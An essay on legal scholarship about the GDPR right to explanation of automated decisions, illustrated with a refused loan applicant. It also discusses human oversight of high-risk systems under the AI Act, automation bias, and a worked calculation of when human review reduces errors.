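Edwards and Veale coined the term "transparency fallacy" for the mistaken belief that giving people information also gives them control or a remedy. They modelled the idea on their criticism of online consent, which people give by accepting policies they rarely read. They fear that explanations will become a similar formality, and possibly a worse one, because an explanation may be meaningless even to someone who reads it carefully.

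The applicant must find out that software made the decision, request an explanation, understand it, spot what is wrong, and persuade the bank or a regulator to act before the explanation helps her. If half of the remaining applicants gave up or failed at each of these five stages, about 3 in 100 would succeed. Edwards and Veale draw here on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that transparency puts the burden of finding and interpreting information on individuals, who may then discover that they have little power to change anything.

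Edwards and Veale also distinguish transparency from accountability. An accountable bank must justify what it did, answer questions and face consequences if its answers are poor. Disclosure is only the first step. They point to the financial industry, where rights to information have not reliably produced fair outcomes.

#### How many people use their rights

Survey evidence supports the premise only indirectly, because it measures awareness more than use. The European Commission surveyed people across the EU for *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019) in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. WeLiveSecurity (2019) reported that 67% of respondents had heard of the regulation, ranging from 44% in France to 90% in Sweden. Of the six GDPR rights named in the survey, 31% of people had heard of all and 27% had heard of none. In a separate survey of 35,000 people by the EU's Agency for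 Fundamental Rights, 51% knew that they could access the data companies held about them, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Most people who have heard of these rights have probably never used them. In 2018 Edwards and Veale wrote that requests for access to personal data take so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. heise's *GDPR*, a later account of how organisations handle such requests, suggests that the public is still not sufficiently aware of the right of access. In the private sector, most requests arose from legal disputes. Many organisations searched only their most common internal systems, so people who make requests may get incomplete answers.

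If most requests come from people already in a dispute, ordinary applicants rarely use the right, but those who do use it have something to win and perhaps a lawyer to help them. A right can also benefit people who never invoke it. For example, every credit agency in the EU must now take account of the ruling in CK's case.

The comparison with consent is also flawed, because a user who consents gives the company a legal basis it might otherwise lack, while an applicant who fails to ask for an explanation gives the bank no new permission. The danger Edwards and Veale describe is mainly political, in that legislators may believe they have dealt with automated decisions and do nothing more.

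### Harms that fall on groups

Sweeney's 25% difference would arise if, to use invented figures, an advert mentioning an arrest appeared in 60 of every 100 searches for black-identifying names and 48 of every 100 searches for white-identifying ones. A woman who searched for her own name and saw the advert would learn nothing about discrimination, because she might well have seen it with a different name. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many searches, as Sweeney did.

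This is the core of the fourth premise. Edwards and Veale argue that most biased systems are biased by accident, so the inputs and weights that a controller discloses may contain nothing suspicious. Researchers find such problems hard to detect even when they have the whole dataset, and an individual with only her own file has much less information. An explanation would also often come too late to help her. American risk scores, for example, may have disadvantaged black defendants for years before anyone demonstrated the pattern.

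Data protection law grew out of human rights law and protects each person separately. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* gives the example of David Carroll, an American professor who wanted to know how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used his data. He hoped his own file would reveal something about how such profiling affects democracy. When the company went into liquidation, he challenged the liquidation process in the public interest, but the court dismissed his appeal.

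Viljoen (2021) draws a more radical conclusion than Edwards and Veale do. She argues that the main wrong in mass data collection is that it can create or worsen unjust relations between people, and she calls for a shift from individual rights to more democratic institutions for governing data. On this view, much of the problem would remain even if a person understood and controlled every use of her own data.

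Later developments have weakened this premise, though less than the other three. When Edwards and Veale wrote, many EU countries had no general system of class actions. Since June 2023, member states have had to apply an EU directive that lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation on behalf of groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. The directive helps a group go to court, but somebody must still discover that the group has suffered harm.

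### Doubts about the human in the loop

Edwards and Veale consider explanations an incomplete remedy, but they put more trust in human review only for certain tasks, such as spotting offensive adverts or search results. A person can usually recognise these at once, while software is bad at it, and Edwards and Veale note that Google and Facebook were hiring many workers to do this.

Edwards and Veale expect people to struggle at least as much as machines do with decisions that combine many variables. A loan officer cannot hold a hundred inputs in her head and judge whether the model weighed them correctly. They cite a suggestion by Dimitra Kamarinou and colleagues that machines may eventually overcome some limits of human decision-makers, in which case an appeal should perhaps go from the human to the machine.

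They offer this as a doubt and cite no experiments that compare reviewers with models. If the doubt is sound, explanation and human review share a weakness, because a model with a hundred interacting inputs is hard to explain to the applicant and hard for the reviewer to check. The doubt applies less to facts outside the model, since a reviewer who can't follow the calculation can still see from a bank statement that the applicant paid the bill in question.

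### Erasure and portability

Edwards and Veale looked for better tools elsewhere in the GDPR, beginning with two other individual rights. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and someone might use this right in three ways.

A data subject could ask the controller to delete the data it holds about her. This is simple for her name and address but less so for inferences about her, which she may most want removed. The Article 29 Working Party had advised that the related right to portability does not cover inferred data. Edwards and Veale thought excluding such data from the right to erasure as well would be hard to reconcile with *Google Spain*.

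Edwards and Veale imagine a woman whose fitness tracker produces data that a model associates with a rare disease. If she dislikes this inference, she could ask the controller to withdraw her data from the trained model. But one person's withdrawal would rarely change anything, since models learn patterns from many examples. To break the association, she would have to persuade the other people in her group to withdraw their data too, and some of them would probably have to reveal private information to organise this.

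Finally, she could claim that the model itself is her personal data. This is more plausible than it sounds, because researchers have reconstructed individual records by querying trained models. Removing her data may require the controller to retrain the model, which can be expensive. If the developer has already sold the model, it has to take, at most, reasonable steps to inform the buyer, and she may have to send the buyer a new request.

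The right to data portability in Article 20 lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the data they have provided to one controller and take it to another. A borrower could take her payment records to a lender whose model she preferred, or keep them in a personal data store and decide who may use them. The right covers only data that a controller processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Edwards and Veale also doubt that consumers would compare algorithms when they rarely switch energy suppliers, and a prisoner seeking parole has no competing supplier.

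Neither right helps the refused applicant much. Erasing her file would not get her a loan, since a lender needs information about her. Edwards and Veale reach a similar conclusion, because both rights again rely on individuals to deal with harms that often affect groups.

### Impact assessments and design

Edwards and Veale place more hope in duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The article specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a bank's credit scoring qualifies. The bank must describe the system and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out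 how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the bank must consult the regulator before it starts processing, and the regulator can prohibit the processing.

An assessment could show that a formula counting years at the current address disadvantages recent immigrants, and the bank could then change the formula before refusing anyone. But the bank would find the problem only if it checked for discrimination. According to Edwards and Veale, early drafts of the GDPR explicitly required an assessment where a system might embed or reinforce discrimination, but the final text mentions this risk only in the recitals. The Working Party later advised that the "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 can include freedom from discrimination.

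Article 25 adds data protection by design, which means building safeguards into a system from the start. The developer might collect only the data the system needs, or replace names with codes. Edwards and Veale hope that such duties will also make models easier to inspect, with clearer records of how each one reached its decisions.

#### Regulators' powers and the duty to audit

Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019), in *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, argue that the debate over the right to an explanation was premature because scholars had studied the wording of four articles and neglected the chapters that give regulators their powers. *The Next Chapter in the GDPR’s “Right to Explanation” Debate*, a working paper by Casey (2018), contains the fullest version of this argument. Under the old Directive, the UK's regulator could fine a company no more than £500,000. The GDPR allows fines of up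 to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the rights in question. Casey calculated that Facebook could face a fine of €1.28 billion. Regulators can also demand information, audit a company's processing and stop it altogether.

On this view, the right's practical effect depends on how regulators interpret it. Under the Working Party's guidelines, companies should explain the criteria behind a decision in simple terms, check their data frequently for bias, and use the results to revise the design. Casey concludes that the right's strength comes from its combination with audits and data protection by design, even if it doesn't give each person a complete explanation. He also points out that Article 35 omits the word "solely", so a bank must assess a scoring system even when its staff make the final decisions. Article 35 therefore covers many of the advisory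 systems that Article 22 misses.

This answers the third premise well, because a large fine can deter a bank without any effort by the applicant. It answers the conclusion less well, since Edwards and Veale recommend the same tools. The disagreement is partly about whether to call an audit part of the right to an explanation or an alternative to it.

The argument also depends on regulators using their powers. Edwards and Veale describe data protection authorities as badly underfunded and short of technical staff. In Vienna, the city authority declined to enforce the first decision in CK's favour.

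### Certification

Article 42 encourages voluntary certification, which Edwards and Veale compare to the way people rely on experts. Someone who buys a house seldom understands the legal work, but she can trust a solicitor who has a law degree, belongs to a professional body and carries insurance. A certifier could examine an algorithm so that applicants do not have to. It could set standards for how developers build the software, or for its results, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants. It could also certify the people and procedures around the software, including those who hear complaints. Each sector could have its own standards, as farming does for different crops.

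Privacy seals have a discouraging history. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, so they risk losing customers if they punish violations. Edwards and Veale cite TrustE, whose seal American companies relied on to show that they met the terms of the Safe Harbor agreement on data transfers from the EU. TrustE had a record of overlooking serious breaches or imposing trivial sanctions. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, partly because of American state surveillance.

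European regulators approved the first EU-wide GDPR certification seal, Europrivacy, only in October 2022, more than four years after the regulation began to apply. There is little evidence that either certification or impact assessments have made automated decisions fairer. Controllers do not have to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can seldom tell whether one was thorough or a formality.

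Edwards and Veale themselves feared "formalistic bureaucratic overkill" without real change, and a survey of company data protection officers, reported in noyb's *GDPR Omnibus* (2026), gives that fear some support. Most of the officers wanted less paperwork but did not want weaker protection for people. noyb is a campaign group with a stake in strong individual rights, and the survey covered workload and priorities, so it does not show whether the paperwork improved any system.

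### Regulators and civil society

Article 80(1) lets an individual authorise a non-profit body that knows the field to complain or go to court for her, but she still has to notice the problem and find the organisation. Under Article 80(2), member states may allow such bodies to act without anyone's instruction, so a consumer group could monitor lenders and challenge a biased model that no applicant had noticed. Edwards and Veale prefer this second approach, but the British government was unwilling to adopt it in 2018.

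American scholars had proposed similar institutions, including a neutral arbiter that would examine the records of automated systems for bias. Edwards and Veale reply that Europe already has such arbiters in its data protection authorities, which can hardly keep up with their existing work.

Campaigners also need access to models and data. Edwards and Veale found no reported British case in which a court had ordered disclosure of a decision-support system's source code. In a 1993 Scottish dispute over compensation for land, the tribunal was troubled that nobody had explained how a computer system had calculated one of the figures. It disregarded the figure without investigating further.

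Edwards and Veale propose a secure depository, in which an archive or library could hold public authorities' models and training data and independent experts could test them without exposing personal information. National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse sensitive data in this way, on computers disconnected from any network. Private companies might also take part if the problem of trade secrets could be resolved.

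### Why systemic oversight may still need individual rights

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, accepts the case for this kind of oversight but denies that it can replace individual rights. She separates three reasons for regulating algorithms. Instrumental concerns are about preventing bad results such as error and bias, which audits can address. Dignitary concerns are about respecting people as individuals with choices of their own. Justificatory concerns are about whether the grounds for a decision are legitimate. Her example, in the extracts on Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance* page, is a driver who speeds on the way to hospital. A human can see that the journey matters, even if nobody designed the system to consider it.

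Kaminski also argues that systemic oversight works worse without individual rights. Under the GDPR, largely only the company and at most its regulator see impact assessments, so the public learns little from them. Individuals can obtain information that the public cannot, and journalists or campaigners can combine the answers individuals receive to show how a system treats a whole group. In an earlier review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she praised Edwards and Veale's wider set of tools but criticised their "almost offhand dismissal" of individual transparency. Without some public scrutiny, she warned, companies might come to dominate the system meant to regulate them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* treats the impact assessment as a link between individual rights and the oversight of systems.

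In 2018, Edwards and Veale thought that collective use of individual rights was unlikely to work. They described volunteers who installed a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe to record political adverts during a British general election. The results were useful, but the volunteers were few and unrepresentative. The drivers who sued Uber and Ola show that people can coordinate when they do the same work for the same company. Refused loan applicants generally don't know one another, so a consumer group would have to find them before they could act together.

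The two sides are closer on the value of individual rights than Kaminski's review implies, since the 2018 paper gives rights "a firm place in the toolbox". Her distinction between the reasons for regulation still reveals a gap in a programme built on audits. An auditor could establish that the bank's model predicts repayment well and makes equally few mistakes about every group, but the refused applicant would still not know why the bank had turned her down, or whether it had a good reason to count her years at her address against her.

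## Crabtree, Urquhart and Chen: people owe the explanation, not machines

Only the bank's staff can tell the refused applicant whether they had a good reason to count her years at an address, because they, not the model, made that choice. On this basis, the computer scientist Andy Crabtree and the technology-law researchers Urquhart and Chen argued in *Right to an Explanation Considered Harmful* (April 2019) that the GDPR requires people, not machines, to explain automated decisions. Their title borrows a formula in use since 1968, when Edsger Dijkstra attacked a common programming command in a letter headed "Go To Statement Considered Harmful". Computer scientists usually use it to criticise a popular habit that leads programmers astray, but Crabtree, Urquhart and Chen use it to criticise a way of reading a law.

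### The reading they reject

On the popular reading, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, so engineers must build machines that can explain themselves. Urquhart and Crabtree later wrote with McGarry, in *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), a paper for human-computer interaction researchers, that explainable AI research stemmed partly from the technical community's "(mis)reading of GDPR". They cite Goodman and Flaxman as the source of that reading. That reading set off debates about how to make automated decisions understandable to citizens and encouraged new techniques, including counterfactuals, while lawyers were still arguing about whether the right existed.

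Nothing in the text of the GDPR supports a duty on the machine to explain, although the popular reading infers one from a right to an explanation that it finds in the regulation's wording. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to provide information, and Article 22(3) refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller". The Court of Justice also put the duty on the controller in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which, according to Loredan (2026) in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, "arguably confirmed" the right.

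The claim that people, not machines, owe the explanation matters only if it changes what counts as an adequate explanation, for instance whether a bank can simply send an automatically generated chart of input weights with each refusal. Otherwise, one could call the claim trivial, since nobody proposed holding software legally responsible, and a bank may use a program to draft its explanation just as it uses one to send the letter.

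A chart of how a score was produced may not itself be an explanation. In *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, Sovrano et al. (2021) distinguish making something explainable from explaining it, which the popular reading treats as the same activity. They draw on an account from ordinary language philosophy in which explaining means trying to help another person understand by answering her questions. On this account, a chart makes the score explainable, and an employee explains the score when she uses the chart to answer a question such as "would it have helped if I had paid that bill in March?" Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) make a compatible point in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, where they find the approximations produced by technical methods closer to scientific models than to everyday explanations.

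### What the reading might harm

The later paper by Urquhart and colleagues, on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, warns developers against chasing explanations instead of acting to prevent harm. Article 13 of the proposal required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Urquhart and colleagues read it together with the article on human oversight and conclude that staff need to interpret the output so that they can prevent harm, although Article 13 alone sounds like a demand for explainable AI. "Action not explanation is imperative", they write, and they warn designers against diving "down the rabbit hole of interpretability". They also cite a study of working machine-learning systems, in which the people using explanation methods were mostly engineers debugging and checking their own models.

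This argument concerns bank staff more than applicants. "Users" in the proposal meant organisations and professionals, and Urquhart and colleagues acknowledge that the draft gave citizens no rights. (The final Act added Article 86.) An employee who can stop a faulty system may need little explanation of it, but a refused applicant cannot stop it and may have nothing to ask for except an explanation.

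Crabtree's research on household technology suggests that ordinary people care less about how machines work than engineers suppose. *Privacy-by-Design*, his University of Nottingham report on a five-year fellowship, describes a study published in the same month as the attack on the right to an explanation. Householders were no more interested in how a smart device reached a decision than in how their central heating worked. They wanted to know whose interests the device served and whether those interests conflicted with their own. The report concludes that social rather than computational accountability matters here.

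The finding is about central heating, so it applies poorly to a person who has just lost something, such as the chance of a mortgage. Part of it still applies, though. An applicant who has been refused may well ask whether the bank tuned its model to predict repayment or to favour customers who pay the most in fees, and she could not learn that from any breakdown of her score.

Explanations may also misdirect blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that people may see a system that explains itself as more capable and more intentional than an opaque one, and may therefore blame it more. Organisations could then use the system as a scapegoat. For example, a letter that reads "the system found your income insufficient" doesn't mention the manager who set the income threshold. The paper still accepts that responsible use of such algorithms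 requires explainable systems; its concern is who appears to be answerable.

### How a decision arose and why it is right

The position depends on distinguishing an explanation of how an output arose from a justification of the decision. "You lost four points because you have lived at your address for only a short time" explains the output. A justification would be that the bank's customers who moved recently have defaulted more often, that the rule improves the bank's predictions, and that staff checked the rule's effect on foreign nationals and found it acceptable. Either statement can be true when the other is false. Software can help establish the explanation, but a justification needs somebody to take responsibility for the reasons and accept the consequences if they turn out to be bad.

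Taylor (2023) draws the same distinction in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that the kind of explanation people want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, and Taylor compares asking an algorithm for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. A commentary on downes.ca objects that humans do not work by articulated reasons either. Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. Crabtree and colleagues point to another option, which is to ask the bank's managers, who are rational beings and chose the model.

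In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas show why even a complete explanation of a model may fail. They distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex for a person to follow, from counterintuitive ones. Suppose a bank finds in its data that people who apply at three in the morning default more often, and deducts a point from their scores. Everyone can follow this rule, but nobody knows why it works or whether it penalises night-shift workers.

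People normally judge a rule by whether it makes sense to them. But lenders use machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody had thought of, so intuition is least reliable where the model is most useful. The Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* summarises Selbst and Barocas's proposed remedy, which is to use documentation to hold the process around the model to account. For the night-time rule, the bank would record why its developers collected the hour of application, what they tested and why they kept it. This supports Crabtree and colleagues more strongly than the discussion of central heating does, because the records concern human choices that no explanation method can recover from the model.

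Wasserman Rozen and colleagues (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, start from the law's side and ask why it makes decision-makers give reasons at all. They identify four functions:

- it leads to better and more just decisions;
- it supports due process, because the person affected can respond;
- it shows that a human being exercised judgement;
- it strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

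Reasons serve these functions mostly through their effect on the person who has to give them. A loan officer who must write down why she refused an application may notice that her reason is poor. Producing a chart after a refusal has no such effect on a model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations to the people affected cannot serve the first three functions but can serve the fourth. This is worrying because the explanation makes the decision look more legitimate without making it better. They are too pessimistic about due process, since an applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her can dispute it whether a person or a machine gave the explanation.

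### What the bank could say about a refusal

Suppose the bank's model is so complex that nobody there can say what moved the applicant's score. A loan officer could still tell her a good deal:

> The bank refuses loans when the estimated chance of default exceeds 8%, and yours was 11%. Of past borrowers with estimates close to yours, about 11 in 100 defaulted. We tested whether the model makes more mistakes about foreign nationals than about citizens, and found no difference. Here is every item of data we used, which I have checked against your documents.

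The bank would have most of this material on file. Urquhart and colleagues list what the proposed AI Act required developers to document, including the main design choices, the assumptions about the people concerned, the test results and an assessment of discriminatory effects. Under the proposal, this file was for regulators and the bodies that certify systems, and an applicant would have no right to see it.

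The applicant could act on the officer's account. If someone else's missed payment is on the list, she can have it removed without knowing its weight. She could argue that 8% is too strict, or ask what the test for nationality measured. She could also supply facts that the data lack. In his fellowship, Crabtree studied showers connected to the internet, which recorded the time and the amount of water used but not who had showered or why. Similarly, the record of a missed payment doesn't show that the applicant was in hospital that week, so she needs to be able to tell a person.

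The loan applicant would not learn from a description of the bank's policy and tests whether correcting the record would get her the loan, or what to change before she applies again. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the bank to explain how it used her own data, so the description would fall short.

American law reaches a similar result through different rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, lenders can't satisfy this duty by citing internal policies or telling an applicant that her score was too low. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that interpreted the rule as barring lenders from claiming that a model is too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars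 in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains. A Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions more generally.

Both legal systems therefore place the duty to explain on people, as Crabtree and colleagues do, and both call for the explanation to include facts about what the software did with this applicant's data. The bank's staff can establish some of those facts by running her application again without the missed payment and comparing the results. An employee still gives the explanation, but could not have explained the refusal without experimenting on the software. Explainable AI tools are thus more useful to the people who owe the explanation than the word "harmful" suggests.

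In the Apple Card dispute of 2019, a husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's. Kim and Routledge (2021), who ground a right to explanation in trust, discuss the case in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. New York's financial regulator reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. An institutional account based on statistics from many applicants can answer the charge of bias against women without telling one woman why her own limit was so low.

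Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people usually have no moral right to an explanation, either of a specific bureaucratic decision or at a higher level. If this is right, moving the duty from machines to managers does not give it a moral basis. It would still be a legal duty in Europe, and legislators can have practical reasons to impose one, such as catching errors.

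### Reasons supplied afterwards

The most serious objection to a human account is that it may be a rationalisation. An officer who doesn't know what moved the score may tell the applicant that her debts were too high, because debts sound like a proper reason. The officer may even believe it. Bordt and colleagues criticised explanations that software computes after the event, but a bank can choose a convenient human account as easily as a convenient chart. The human account is worse in one respect, because an auditor can't recompute an officer's thinking the way they can a chart.

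A defender could answer that legal reasons have never been accounts of what the decision-maker was thinking. A judge's written opinion may leave out the hunch that came first, but an appeal court can still review the reasons it gives. The judge is committed to those reasons, so if one is found to be wrong, the judgment may be overturned. The bank's letter can meet the same standard. If the applicant proves that her debts are half what the officer said, and the bank then lends to her, the debts were a real reason, whereas they probably were not if the bank refuses again and cites something else.

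Buijsman (2026) replies more constructively that decisions supported by opaque systems can still be explainable if the AI has the right role. In lending, the AI might provide one input to the decision, like a surveyor who values a house. For example, a bank could decide in advance to lend when the applicant's income covers the repayments, she has no unpaid defaults and her estimated risk is below 8%. The model supplies only the risk estimate, and an officer applies the policy. The officer can then give the grounds the bank actually used. Only the risk estimate is opaque, and the bank can test its reliability.

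How much Buijsman's reply helps depends on which ground decides the case. If the applicant's income is too low, the officer can explain the refusal completely. If the risk estimate is the only ground, the officer can say only that the model put her risk at 11%, which tells her nothing new. In SCHUFA a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so calling it one factor among several would have been accurate only on paper. The reply is therefore most convincing where people make the decision with a model's help, and it does much less for solely automated refusals.

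### The two criticisms together

Edwards and Veale ask what an explanation achieves, while Crabtree and colleagues ask who has to give it. Both can be right, because a manager could give a loan applicant an honest and complete account of why she was refused and still leave her with no means of getting a loan.

Edwards and Veale, like Urquhart and colleagues, are suspicious of the technical search for explainable algorithms. Edwards and Veale thought the search for a right to an explanation could be a distraction, and Urquhart and colleagues want designers to look beyond explanation to the setting in which people use a system. Both would rather engineers and lawyers worked on the organisation around the model.

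The transparency fallacy can also apply when a person gives the explanation. An applicant who has to find the weak point in a manager's account carries much the same burden as before, though she can at least ask questions. But a human explanation can also include more than Edwards and Veale expected of an individual explanation. They argued that one person's file cannot reveal harm to a group. A manager who has to justify the address rule would need to cite evidence about the group, namely the rule's effect on foreign nationals, and would have to measure that effect if nobody had. Such a duty could lead the bank to drop a bad rule before any applicant complained, but only if the manager who gives the reasons also has the power to change the rule.

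## What makes human oversight effective

Human oversight can take the form of individual review or system-level oversight. In individual review, a bank clerk who reopens a refused applicant's file can spot a missed payment that belongs to another customer and give her the loan. In system-level oversight, a manager who studies a year of refusals can discover that the model treats recent immigrants badly, and can change it or switch it off. The manager would not notice the misplaced payment in the averages, and the clerk cannot see a pattern of discrimination in a single file. A bank may have neither kind of oversight even if an employee signs every letter.

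### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In other words, the clerk must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when he should, be in command of his own attention and actions, and want to do the job properly. He can meet three of these conditions and still fail because of the fourth:

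- Without power, he finds the other customer's payment on the applicant's file and approves her loan, but the lending software sends the application back to the model, which refuses it again.
- Without knowledge, he is free to approve any loan, but his screen shows only the score, so he can't notice the wrong payment.
- Without self-control, he has the authority and the full file, but it is his 200th of the day and he no longer takes in what he reads.
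- Without fitting intentions, he sees the mistake and could correct it, but he earns a bonus for keeping defaults low and prefers to leave a doubtful applicant refused.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how fully a reviewer must meet each condition depends on the setting. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone who reviews the output of a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

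One cause can undermine several conditions at once. Time pressure limits what the clerk can find out and, in extreme cases, leaves him no time to act. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can affect his knowledge, his self-control and his intentions. He may miss a forged payslip because the software did not flag it (an omission error), or refuse a good customer because of a low score that her bank statements contradict (a commission error). Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with reliable systems. If the model has been right for months, the clerk has good reason to turn his attention to other work, and he then misses the model's rare mistakes.

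### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For credit scoring, the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

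- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Reversing an output is a form of individual review, while monitoring and stopping the system are mainly system-level oversight. Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

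These provisions cover power and knowledge fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about intentions, and they point out that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for the refused applicant, because the mistake in her case is in the input.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR also promises human intervention, but it works differently.

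| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions based on contract or consent | Uses of high-risk systems, including those that only advise a person |
| Who must act | The controller | The provider, with the deployer supplying suitable staff |
| When | After the decision, if the data subject asks | Throughout the system's use |
| Aim | To protect the person whom the decision concerns | To reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
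| What the applicant can demand | A human reviewer, a hearing for her views and a chance to contest the decision | Nothing under Article 14 itself |

A bank could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act without reconsidering an applicant's case. It could also provide the human reviewer required by Article 22(3) of the GDPR without checking whether that person knows anything about the model. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) narrows the gap between the two provisions by treating the components of meaningful involvement as also relevant to reviews under Article 22(3).

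If a bank involves a person meaningfully in a decision, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. By contrast, the law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A bank therefore has no reason to add a nominal reviewer to avoid that classification.

#### Awareness of automation bias

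Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find the duty it places on providers badly matched to the causes of automation bias. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and the office environment also contribute, and only deployers can change those. Article 26(2) does not mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to address the causes they control.

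Requiring awareness of automation bias may also achieve little, because a provider could add a paragraph about it to the manual and claim to have complied. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but they admit that enforcement would be difficult. One bad decision does not prove that the reviewer was biased, and rerunning the reviewer's work as an experiment would be expensive. A court would probably rely on a psychologist's assessment of the working conditions, including time stamps that show how long the reviewer spent on each file. The European standard meant to turn Article 14 into engineering practice was still unfinished in February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

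They add that a bank may comply with both articles of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. After SCHUFA, whether a decision is solely automated depends on how strongly the final decision draws on the score. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still follow every score.

### When a review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. This corrects 200 errors but creates 190 new ones (2% of 9,500), so after 390 reversals the bank has 490 errors instead of 500. If the reviewer reversed 3% of the right decisions, the bank would have 585 errors, more than with no review at all.

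| Share of wrong decisions reversed | Share of right decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 50% | 3% | 250 | 285 | 535 |

Let *a* be the share of wrong decisions that he reverses and *b* the share of right ones. The review reduces the number of errors only if

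500 × *a* > 9,500 × *b*, which means *a* / *b* > 19.

If a model errs in 5% of cases, a human reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. In general, if a share *e* of the model's decisions is wrong, this ratio must exceed (1 − *e*) / *e*. The threshold is 4 for a model that errs in 20% of cases and 99 for one that errs in 1%, so a more accurate model is harder to improve by review.

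Automation bias makes *a* too small. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, which makes *b* too large. A warning about automation bias could raise both. In the last row of the table, the warning has made the reviewer more sceptical. He catches 50% of the wrong decisions instead of 40%, but reverses 3% of the right ones instead of 2%, which leaves 45 more errors than before. Laux and Ruschemeier see a related danger that providers may encourage overcorrection, because Article 14 warns only against relying on the machine too much.

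A high rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. If the bank told its clerk to reverse a tenth of all decisions and he picked them at random, he would correct 50 errors and create 950.

The calculation counts every error equally, but a wrongful refusal may harm an applicant far more than a bad loan harms the bank. If correcting one error is worth as much as avoiding five new ones, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8.

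The bank can also lower the required ratio by choosing which cases the clerk sees. Suppose it sends him only the 1,000 applications closest to the cut-off, and these include 300 of the 500 errors. The required ratio falls to 700 / 300, or about 2.3. If the clerk reverses 40% of wrong decisions and 3% of right ones, he corrects 120 errors and creates 21, leaving 401 in total. Borderline cases are harder, so he might do worse, but even if he reversed 10% of the right decisions, only 450 errors would remain. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

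Requests under Article 22(3) may have a similar effect. If applicants with mistakes in their files are more likely to complain, the reviewer sees a higher share of wrong decisions than in a random sample, and the applicants can tell the reviewer what to check.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green compared the role these policies give people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts the policies.

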